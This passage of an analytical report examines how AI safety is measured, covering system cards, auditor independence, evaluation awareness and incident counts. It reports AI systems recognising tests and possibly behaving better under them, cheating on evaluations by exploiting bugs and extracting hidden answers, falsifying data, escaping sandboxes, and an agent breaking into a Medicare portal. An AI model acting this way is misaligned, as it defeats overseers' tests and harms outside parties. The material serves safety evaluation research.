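Scorecards take much of their evidence from system cards, in which developers report their own tests of a model at release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, is a good one to examine because Anthropic discloses more than most developers. If this card has the weaknesses of a vendor's report, other developers' shorter cards probably have them too.

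Anthropic chose the tests, ran most of them and interpreted the results. It also published several unfavourable results. Without the extra safeguards Anthropic adds for customers, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the company's tests of agents. It gave slightly fewer harmless answers to single requests than Opus 5 did, and in longer conversations it got worse on surveillance and influence operations. McAfee's press release contained no comparable admissions.

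Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), leads its safety summary with the "best scores of any model to date" on the company's automated behavioural audit, in which Anthropic puts the model through simulated situations and grades what it does. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026), a VentureBeat article, accurately attributed the claim to Anthropic and added that the audit has roughly 2,000 scenarios. But no outsider had repeated the audit, and readers are even less able than the reporter to judge whether the scenarios resemble real work.

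Anthropic also sets the thresholds. It treats Opus 5.5 as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons, a level it calls CB-1, but not with novel ones, which it calls CB-2. One reason it gives is that the model's failings limit how far it can "substitute for scarce human expertise". Anthropic had rewritten the CB-2 threshold in those terms only months earlier. Under the older wording, a model crossed the threshold if it could significantly help people who wanted such weapons. The blogger thezvi objected in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new version is strictly harder to cross, and noted that Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the system card.

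Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change, since almost any competent model helps a weapons-maker a little, and whether it can replace a rare expert is arguably closer to the real danger. But a reader who sees "not CB-2" on two cards from the same year could easily assume that both models passed the same test. The contents page of Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists this change together with an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. It also lists Claude's review of Anthropic's assessment of the risk from Claude.

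Some verdicts depend on judgement because the tests have become too easy. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, complained that Anthropic's tests of autonomy no longer distinguish between models, so the company relies on "vibes". For Opus 5.5, Anthropic states that its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its research. Only Anthropic has the data to calculate this, and the result determines which precautions it has to take.

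Anthropic's wording for overall risk has also changed. In June, Anthropic (2026) corrected the card for two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, because it had rated the risk from misalignment "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. It also admitted in that update that it had described a change in grading that did not apply to the published scores. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 still rated the risk for Fable 5 "very low". By 1 September, in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company had raised the rating to "low", after disclosing incidents involving its models.

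Anthropic deserves credit for revising its assessment in response to real events and publishing the revision. But it gave no number for either term, so no record of incidents could show that "low" was wrong. If it had put the chance of a serious incident at, say, 1% a year, outsiders could eventually compare that estimate with what happened, as EPSS's developers do every month with their own forecasts.

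Comparisons between developers are harder still, because each one picks its own tests. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi proposes that every developer run all the tests that any of them runs. This would be expensive, and developers could all train for the shared tests, but it would at least stop a company from choosing only the tests it does well on.

### Good grades and frequent incidents

Liu and colleagues were able to test their ratings against a thousand breaches. The AI Safety Index reports no such test. A naive comparison of its grades with disclosed incidents would suggest, oddly, that a good grade is a warning sign. The two companies with the best grades, Anthropic and OpenAI, disclosed the best-known incidents of 2026, in which their agents broke out of test environments. Mistral has the worst grade and has made no comparable disclosure.

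Cybersecurity researchers have run into the same puzzle. *SoK: Quantifying Cyber Risk* (Woods and Böhme, 2021) reviewed studies of what makes organisations more or less likely to suffer a compromise. In simple comparisons, organisations that spent more on security or installed more updates were compromised more often. Woods and Böhme regard these results as spurious because the comparisons ignore how hard attackers are trying and how much there is to attack. A bank attracts more criminals than a bakery and has far more computers, so it spends more on security and still suffers more break-ins. Studies that accounted for both factors found that security did help to explain which organisations were compromised, especially when they measured security in several ways.

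AI developers differ in exposure too, and in how thoroughly they monitor for incidents. Suppose one company's agents carry out 100 million tasks in a year and cause ten serious incidents, of which the company detects and reports eight. Another company's agents carry out 10 million tasks and cause four serious incidents, but its monitoring is so poor that it has only a one-in-ten chance of detecting and reporting each one, so on average it reports 0.4. The second company's agents cause four times as many serious incidents per task, but on average it reports one-twentieth as many.

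Model capability could also affect both grades and incident rates. A weak model can't break out of a test environment however badly its developer behaves, so the companies with the most capable models may have more incidents and also more reason to build up a safety team. Nine companies are too few for any statistical correction to separate these effects. Even if grades and incident rates were unrelated, a sample of nine would show a rank correlation of about 0.7 or stronger, positive or negative, about one time in twenty.

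A fairer comparison would count harms that come to light without the developer's help, such as through lawsuits or victims' complaints, and divide that count by how much people use each model. The Future of Life Institute already collects some of the lawsuits. Companies would have to supply the usage figures, which are among the things they disclose least.

### Who pays the auditor

The proposed remedy is to have outsiders check what developers report. An experiment in another industry provides good evidence that the terms of such a check matter. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that audited their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment, run with the regulator, that changed this for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the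 auditors, a central fund paid them, and a second team checked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

AI developers mostly still choose their own testers. According to the Future of Life Institute, almost no company gets a truly independent review of its safety evaluations, and some, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI, offer to pay outside testers. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, reviewed Opus 5.5 without payment. According to its summary (METR, 2026), it had access to the model through Anthropic's API for ten business days, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it.

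METR tested whether Opus 5.5 would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic. METR states that it did not set out to verify compliance with any of Anthropic's thresholds or to assess the model's alignment. In its card, Anthropic reports that external testing was "consistent with" its own conclusion about AI research. In the launch announcement, it names METR among the outside evaluators directly before praising the model's alignment scores. Each statement may be accurate, but a hurried reader could credit METR with checking far more than it did.

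In June, OpenAI gave METR deeper access for its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol but kept tighter control of the result. METR (2026) could read the model's raw reasoning and use a version it calls "railfree", but it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR's (2026) March review of Anthropic's own report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage its work was the closest thing to a real audit. Anthropic let METR see the report without redactions, so METR could criticise the argument as well as the model. An unpaid reviewer doesn't have the incentive that corrupted Gujarat's auditors, but it still depends on the developer to invite it back.

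In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both said they would embed external evaluators with "employee-like access", which could let the evaluators examine far more than a finished model. On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, under the accord each company should have an external party assess its internal controls and report to a committee of the company's board. The commitments are voluntary, and companies need not publish the reports to their boards. The commitments also do not settle who pays the assessor or what it may see, and they cover safety practices rather than harm.

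State legislators are also turning to outside auditors. The Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among the state laws that are in force or due to take effect. California's AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also collect reports of misconduct. Enrolment might drive out incompetent or dishonest auditors, but developers could still hire whichever enrolled auditor they expect to be most lenient. Gujarat's regulator removed that choice, and a state faces no technical obstacle to doing the same for AI by charging developers a fee and assigning the auditors itself.

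The larger gap is in what auditors look at. METR's reviews cover capabilities and arguments about risk, and the accord covers controls, so an AI company could pass all of these checks and then suffer the equivalent of Target's breach a few weeks later. An evaluator with an employee's access to the logs could count the serious incidents at each company under one definition, check a sample of the logs for incidents the company missed, and divide the total by the number of tasks its agents carried out. No scorecard does this now, and the evaluator could publish the result only if the company's lawyers allowed it.

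## Test results from models that recognise a test

Benchmarks, refusal rates and red-team exercises indicate how a model will behave with customers only if it behaves much the same way in tests. Models often recognise tests, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and some may behave differently when they do. A test of honesty would then lose construct validity, because it would measure how honest a model is when it thinks someone is checking.

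Most things that security teams measure, such as unpatched servers, can't recognise a test and change in response. The nearest exception is malware that looks for signs that it is being analysed.

### Malware that stays quiet under analysis

Security companies study suspicious programs by running them in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can do no damage. Some malware checks for signs of a sandbox and does nothing harmful if it finds them, so the analyst may classify it as safe. For *Longitudinal Study of the Prevalence of Malware Evasive Techniques* (2021), Maffia, Nisi and colleagues ran 183,340 Windows programs, including harmless ones for comparison, through a tool that recognises 53 ways of resisting analysis. More than 40% of the malware from 2020 used at least one, up from about 30% in 2016.

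Analysts can catch such programs by running them in several environments and comparing their behaviour. They have also made sandboxes more realistic, and malware authors have responded by looking for subtler signs of a sandbox. *A Measurement Study of AI-Environment Realism Gaps in Malware-Analysis Sandboxes* (2026) cites earlier work in which traces of ordinary use were enough to tell real computers from sandboxes with 92.86% accuracy.

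However, malware checks for virtual machines, which are computers simulated in software, have become less common. Many sandboxes are virtual machines, but so are many of the real servers that companies now run. Maffia and colleagues think the checks have probably declined because malware that avoided virtual machines would miss many of its targets.

Malware recognises a test through a check that a criminal wrote into it on purpose, and an analyst can find that check in the code. A language model needs no such check, because a system that is good at working out what a text is about can also work out that a text looks like an exam. Finding that ability in a model doesn't show whether the model acts on it. Malware analysts also start out suspicious of a program, while an AI developer hopes that a test will show no bad behaviour.

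### How testers detect evaluation awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognises a test is to read its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, and count how often it mentions a test. Testers can also show a model transcripts and ask which came from tests. Researchers with access to a model's internal activity can train a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell whether the model is processing a test or a real request. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could distinguish the two in all six models examined, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

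These methods can produce very different results for the same model. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues applied three measures to OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They had separate runs of the model classify transcripts, and they searched its chain of thought for statements that it was in an alignment test. They also searched for metagaming, which is reasoning about how the model's overseers will grade, reward or monitor it.

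| What GPT-5.2 was working on | Classified as a test when asked | Chain of thought mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests built from real conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming (covert disobedience) | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

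GPT-5.2 could identify nearly every conventional test when asked, but it mentioned an alignment test in only about a quarter of its attempts at the scheming tests. Counting such mentions in the chain of thought therefore gives a figure closer to a minimum than to an estimate of how often a model could recognise a test.

Models can also mention the possibility of a test less often while getting better at recognising tests. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, tested whether models would sabotage safety research at a simulated AI company. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned the possibility of a test in 36.3% of cases and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. But when asked to pick out the tests, Opus did slightly better than Sonnet. The rate of mentions also depends on how testers count them, because the software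 that ran the scenarios could rewind a conversation when the model became suspicious and try another approach. Counting only the final version of each conversation gives a lower rate.

### The rates in recent models

In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found that Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%.

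Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier Anthropic models did. It also reports that Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested, which the model does not always put into words. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models were better at detecting tests, although the largest Llama model in the study had only 70 billion parameters.

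Astra's true rate may be higher than Apollo's figures. Transformer, a news site about AI, points out that Astra puts less of its reasoning into words than its predecessors did. OpenAI also found in its own tests that Astra's chain of thought contained less evidence of misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

Awareness at this level makes good results hard to interpret. In one of Apollo's tests, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that it could infer little about Astra's alignment from low rates of misbehaviour, given the model's awareness and the short testing period.

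That is a reasonable judgement of the 0.17% figure, but the test awareness Apollo could see is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. If Astra had suspected a test in half of these runs and never falsified data in them, but had been as bad as Sol in the other half, it would have falsified data in about 18% of runs overall. Either Astra really is better at this task, or it suspected a test far more often than its chain of thought showed.

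### Recognising a test and acting on it

OpenAI calls it oversight gaming when a model acts on its reasoning about graders or monitors in a way that undermines the meaning of the result. OpenAI has another model read the chain of thought to find such cases, but acknowledges that this can't establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

OpenAI gave models very hard hacking exercises and planted a decoy, an easier target outside the assignment. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the set-up is contrived and that Astra reasoned about its grading in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says this reasoning was mostly about whether the exercise was deliberately impossible, which is different from spotting the decoy. Sol, the model that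 attacked the decoy, did reason about how it was constructed.

Better evidence comes from changing a model's awareness of being tested and observing how it behaves. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview by suppressing the internal activity associated with recognising a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings, the model then cooperated more with misuse and with harmful instructions from its operator. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little, and the altered model still misbehaved less than unaltered Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Awareness therefore seems to have improved some test results, but not to explain most of the model's good behaviour. The intervention may have changed more than awareness, so how much awareness contributed is uncertain.

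A model that thinks it is being tested may also behave worse, because it assumes that nobody can get hurt. AISI put Astra in simulated hacking exercises where it appeared to have accidental internet access. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. It often considered that the environment might be simulated, but AISI doesn't yet know how much that affected its actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the results overstate the danger. But in earlier security incidents, models from other developers went out of scope after wrongly stating that parts of their environment were simulated.

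Much evaluation awareness is probably harmless. Someone who recognises a maths problem as an exam question can still solve it honestly, and GPT-5.2 recognised almost all of the competition maths questions that Williams and colleagues gave it as tests. When GPT-5.2 mistook a real conversation for a test, the user was often trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. In CheatBench, agents that suspected a test cheated no less often than agents that did not. On 54,218 simulated coding tasks, OpenAI found 53% fewer serious violations by Astra than by Sol. The reduction was 57% when OpenAI left out the tasks in which either model showed awareness, so the awareness it could detect did not produce the improvement.

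These results are reassuring about particular behaviours, but testers don't know in advance which behaviours change when a model suspects a test. A model might misbehave in 2% of the tasks it thinks are real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspected a test 90% of the time during testing, the measured rate would be 0.2%, a tenth of the rate customers would see. If its suspicion didn't affect its behaviour, the two rates would be the same. The test result alone can't show which is the case.

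### Three time horizons for one model

A model can spoil a measurement without hiding anything. In June 2026 the evaluator METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR found that Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same software, by exploiting bugs in the tests or using methods the task ruled out. In one case Sol extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

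| How METR scores the cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | outside the tests' reliable range |

None of the three rules measures what Sol could do without cheating. Scoring cheating as failure assumes that Sol could not have solved the task properly, which probably makes the figure too low. Scoring it as success gives Sol credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative, and the upper end of the interval is more than five years of full-time work.

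The choice also determines how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, Sol would have looked like a huge advance. METR considers none of the figures robust. It still concluded, from the long-term trend and from other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models.

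METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. The concern is sensible, but it resembles the unfalsifiable claims Herley found in security, because bad results count against a model and good results may too. METR's response is to look beyond the test, at the developer's internal systems and at how it trained the model.

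### More realistic tests

Virtual machines became harder for malware to avoid once real servers ran on them. AI testers hope for the same effect from tests that look exactly like ordinary work, because a model couldn't then behave well only in the test.

Souly and colleagues copied the tools and working environment of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and ran ordinary coding tasks in the copy. They then asked models to distinguish records of these runs from records of real work at AISI. Most of the models did worse than chance, and the best, the early version of Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. However, the models could still recognise the sabotage scenarios as tests, because the tasks themselves were unusually sensitive.

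The researchers argue that a model's suspicion of being tested matters less if the same tasks come up in real use, because the model would be equally suspicious there. That holds for a company that already gives its models such work, but models probably don't yet do many of the most worrying tasks. In a later round of tests on newer Claude models, UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* found no spontaneous sabotage in 297 scenarios. Every model could reliably distinguish the scenarios from real use when asked, so AISI could not rule out that awareness of being tested had affected the result.

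Williams and colleagues at OpenAI start from real conversations instead. They take a conversation with an older model, remove everything after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. Automated graders count each kind of misbehaviour in these responses to forecast how often it will occur after release. The same graders later check real conversations with the new model, so OpenAI can compare its forecast with the rate users encountered, as the developers of EPSS do with theirs.

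GPT-5.2 showed about as little awareness of being tested in these tests as in real use. In 13 cases, the rate of some kind of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models. The method correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts.

The forecasts of exact rates were less accurate. For GPT-5.4, they were closer in only 11 of 20 categories than an assumption that rates would not change, and they were no better on average. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and found 35.2, a 21-fold error that it attributes mainly to differences between the simulation and the real product. A security team would still learn more from a forecast that can be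 proved wrong this clearly than from a click rate with no forecast.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When Williams and colleagues repeated it with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Checking those forecasts still requires the rates from real traffic, which only developers can measure and which they publish selectively.

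Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files, websites and other systems that change. OpenAI has another model imitate those systems. When a judge had to pick the real record from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time with GPT-5.5, which is almost chance, and 42.6% of the time with Astra. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models had produced that traffic, so the comparison isn't exact, but the simulation may be less convincing to newer models.

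The method also covers rare catastrophes poorly. Williams and colleagues note that a failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a sample of one million, and that old conversations may not include the tasks people will give a more capable model. Testers still have to stage those situations to see how a model behaves in them, and models recognise staged situations most easily.

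## Incident counts and missing base rates

Incident counts cover what AI systems did to real people and organisations, so a model cannot distort them by recognising a test. Of the five metrics, they come closest to measuring outcomes. But they include only incidents that someone noticed and reported, and they give no base rate without a figure for exposure.

### Counts built from the news

The AI Incident Database is a public collection that opened in 2020. According to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024), one of its inspirations was cybersecurity's CVE programme, which gives each published software flaw an identifier. Anyone with a copy of the software can check a flaw, but most people know about an AI incident only because a journalist wrote about it.

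People submit reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database, and editors decide whether AI was sufficiently involved and whether the event caused harm or nearly did. Under the database's rules, editors usually add later articles about the same event to the existing incident, so heavy coverage of one event doesn't inflate the incident count. In 2024 the database held more than 750 incidents, documented in over 3,000 reports.

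Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%. The annual number stayed below 100 until 2022. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* notes that editors keep adding incidents to past years, so the figures are not final. Editors have had a year longer to add incidents from 2024 than from 2025, so the eventual rise may be larger.

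The count also depends on the editors. Stanford HAI notes that manual review produces better records but slows additions, and that coverage leans towards English-language media and prominent cases. Because there is no agreed definition of AI, the editors of the AI Incident Database accept or reject reports under a set of rules that keeps growing.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a larger and more automated count. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o, sort the roughly 1,000 AI-related events into three groups: incidents, which caused harm; hazards, which plausibly could; and unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event takes the most common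 label among its articles.

About ten events a day remain after this process. The same document also gives an average of 30 a day, but the monthly totals fit the lower number. Stanford HAI reports a monthly peak of 435 in January 2026 and a six-month average of 326 a month, or about 11 a day.

Because so few events are kept, even a small error rate can distort the count. If the models wrongly kept one in 200 of the 990 or so events they should discard, they would add five false entries a day, about half of the total. The OECD's description includes no error rate for this step. Articles that appear more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate event, so a scandal that unfolds over weeks could be counted more than once. The OECD switched to language models only in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older events, which makes long-run trends hard to interpret.

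The OECD's own *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. This suits the data better than treating the total as a measure of harm, though a theme's share can rise because journalists lost interest in another.

News coverage can fall while harm rises. An analysis published by the AI Incident Database lists readers' interests among the factors that may shape reporting. The first company to lose money to a cloned voice makes headlines, but the ten-thousandth probably won't, so this kind of fraud could become common while the databases record fewer cases of it.

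### What a doubled count could mean

Suppose that last year people used AI systems a billion times, 1,000 of those uses caused harm, and journalists reported one harm in ten. The count was 100 and the base rate was one harm per million uses. This year the count is 200. Each of these invented cases would produce it:

| What changed | Uses | Share of harms reported | Actual harms | Harms per million uses |
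|---|---|---|---|---|
| People used AI four times as much | 4 billion | 10% | 2,000 | 0.5 |
| People used AI twice as much | 2 billion | 10% | 2,000 | 1 |
| Journalists reported a larger share | 1 billion | 20% | 1,000 | 1 |
| AI failed more often | 1 billion | 10% | 2,000 | 2 |
| AI failed far more often and journalists lost interest | 1 billion | 5% | 4,000 | 4 |

The base rate could have halved, stayed the same or quadrupled. Knowing the number of uses would settle only part of this, because that number is the same in the last three rows. Telling those rows apart would also require knowing what share of harms gets reported.

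The rise from 233 to 362 incidents in the AI Incident Database does not show whether AI became safer or more dangerous in 2025. OpenAI said that ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. If every incident in the database involved a chatbot, and journalists covered a constant share of them, a 55% rise in incidents would suggest that incidents per user fell. But the database also covers driverless cars and other systems unrelated to ChatGPT, and journalists' interest in AI has changed.

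### Three denominators for a hospital

In *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, Santoro (2026) calls the lack of exposure data the most important unsolved measurement problem in the field. He encountered it while advising a project that tries to sort types of AI incident into phases, from rare to rapidly spreading to endemic, which requires estimates of both harm and use.

Santoro cites an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies use software to track job applicants, but calculating a rate of discrimination would require the number of hiring decisions that AI influenced. Employers don't have to disclose that number, and the software's sellers don't report it. For deepfakes, it isn't even clear what the denominator should be. It could be the number of fake videos made, the number of people who saw them, or the number of situations in which a fake video could do damage.

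He treats medicine as the hardest case and offers three candidates. The narrowest is a model output, such as a risk score, whether or not a doctor sees it. The next is a clinical decision in which a doctor responds to an AI recommendation. The broadest is a patient encounter in which any AI system was active.

The choice of denominator can greatly change the incident rate. Suppose 20 patients come to harm in a year at a hospital where AI was active in 10,000 encounters, contributed to 50,000 decisions and produced 2 million outputs. The rate is one harm per 500 encounters, one per 2,500 decisions or one per 100,000 outputs. A supplier could halve the rate per output, without preventing any harm, by making its software recalculate every risk score twice as often.

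Decisions look like the best of the three denominators. A hospital could count them if its electronic records marked which decisions AI had informed, but most records don't yet do this. Encounters are easier to estimate, but they group trivial uses of AI with those that determined the treatment. As Santoro acknowledges, even a perfectly accurate rate per decision would not show that AI caused the harm, because some of those patients would have been harmed anyway. Establishing that would require comparing them with similar patients treated without AI.

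American rules are not moving towards better records. In April Santoro warned that the health department wanted to drop some disclosure requirements for AI tools. The Legal 500's *ONC's HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) reports that the final rule, published on 28 October, removes requirements to disclose information about predictive tools and to manage their risks. These requirements would have made a denominator easier to build, though they would not have produced one.

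Santoro goes too far, though, when he calls a numerator without a denominator "uninterpretable". If use doubles and the rate stays flat, twice as many people get hurt, and a hospital or a fraud squad has to deal with all of them. A single incident can also reveal a weakness nobody knew about. The denominator is essential for judging whether systems are getting safer or whether a precaution works.

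### Crashes per mile

Santoro's exception is self-driving cars, where companies and regulators can count crashes and also know how far the cars drove. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, compared crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver with estimates for human drivers in the same areas. They reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. None of the AI safety metrics in the earlier sections can be used to compare outcomes per unit of exposure with a human baseline in this way.

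Even when Waymo's mileage is known, comparing its crash rate with that of human drivers requires an estimate of the human rate. Many drivers never tell the police about minor crashes, whereas Waymo must report them. Researchers therefore adjust the human rate upwards, and for minor crashes, Waymo's apparent improvement over human drivers depends heavily on that adjustment. The adjustment matters less for serious injuries because fewer of them go unreported. Waymo's staff chose how to make the comparison, but they published enough data for outsiders to try a different method.

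Tesla also reports crash rates, but its figures are much weaker evidence because they compare different kinds of driving. For years the company compared miles per crash with its driver-assistance software on against the average for American cars. Critics objected that people use such software mostly on motorways, where crashes are less frequent per mile, and that the driver is still supposed to be watching the road.

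Santoro partly credits compulsory reporting for the good data on cars, which slightly overstates its role. The federal road-safety regulator has required companies to report crashes since 2021, but its order did not require them to report the corresponding mileage. California collects mileage from companies that test on its roads. For much of the remaining mileage, outsiders have relied on what companies chose to publish.

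### Who has to report, and what

So far, compulsory reporting in cybersecurity has mostly meant waiting for the rules. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* reports that attacks on the software company SolarWinds and on the Colonial Pipeline persuaded Congress that voluntary reporting left the government unaware of major incidents. In 2022 Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA). The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed a rule to implement it in April 2024 but missed the legal deadline of October 2025. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the agency then missed a September 2026 target and sent the final rule to the White House on 1 October, and that the review was still pending on 11 November. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears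 Completion* (2026) forecasts that the rule will take effect in early 2027, about five years after the law passed.

Governments have written reporting duties for AI more quickly, but most of them are narrow or have yet to start:

| Law | Who reports | What they report | Deadline | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIRCIA (US) | Critical infrastructure organisations | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours | Pending |
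| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Large developers of the most powerful models | Safety incidents | 72 hours | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Providers of the most powerful models | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
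| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for uses such as hiring | Serious incidents | 15 days, less for deaths | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The last row records a postponement. Santoro expected European incident reporting to begin in August 2026, but in July the EU delayed its requirements for high-risk systems. The later date applies to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

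None of these incident reports has to state how many requests a model answered or how many tasks its agents carried out. CIRCIA would still supply a crude measure of exposure, because it applies to a defined group of about 316,000 organisations, a CISA estimate cited in Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). If they reported 3,160 incidents in a year, that would be one per hundred organisations. Verizon's breach count has no such denominator. Dividing AI incidents by the number of developers would be pointless, because a handful of companies account for most use.

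The threshold for reporting an incident matters as much as the deadline. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, report complaints that CIRCIA's proposed definition would flood the agency with trivial reports. California's SB 53 risks too few reports, because it covers only deaths and injuries from stolen or uncontrolled models, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models deceiving their developer in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If an agent broke into a foreign government's website without hurting anyone, the developer would probably not have to report it. California could therefore receive almost no reports in a year with many serious failures.

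### Eighty-four days

Such a break-in happened in June 2026, after OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards to research medical spending in Australia. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent failed to get non-public data from one agency, then broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

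OpenAI emailed the responsible agency on 10 September, which Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts as 84 days after the breach. That figure combines a failure of monitoring with a failure of disclosure. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, so OpenAI took up to 55 days to notice the breach and at least 29 more to tell anyone affected. Government staff then took another nine days to inform the prime minister's office.

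On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six cases. These included covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet, according to Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026). They did not include the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about for at least five weeks. A likely reason, reported by Tom's Hardware, is that OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. The delay may protect a victim whose server is still vulnerable, but it also means that anyone counting OpenAI's published cases will see the harmless ones first.

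The six cases were a tiny part of what developers were examining. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article of 26 September, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. Her sources were unnamed. The incidents included both failed and successful attempts, and some came from tests meant to provoke misbehaviour. Most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies.

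Whether "tens of thousands" of incidents is alarming depends on the number of test runs. Mills' sources put that number at hundreds of thousands or more. According to Information Age, OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach came after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". If there were 30,000 incidents, the rate would be 10% for 300,000 runs or 0.001% for 3 billion. These rates differ by a factor of 10,000, and readers have no way to choose between them.

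A rate also needs a description of the test runs it came from. Mills notes that Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of certain test runs, all of which involved a task it could not finish without escaping. Multiplying 1.5% by the number of tasks customers give the model would produce a large but meaningless number.

### Rates from real conversations

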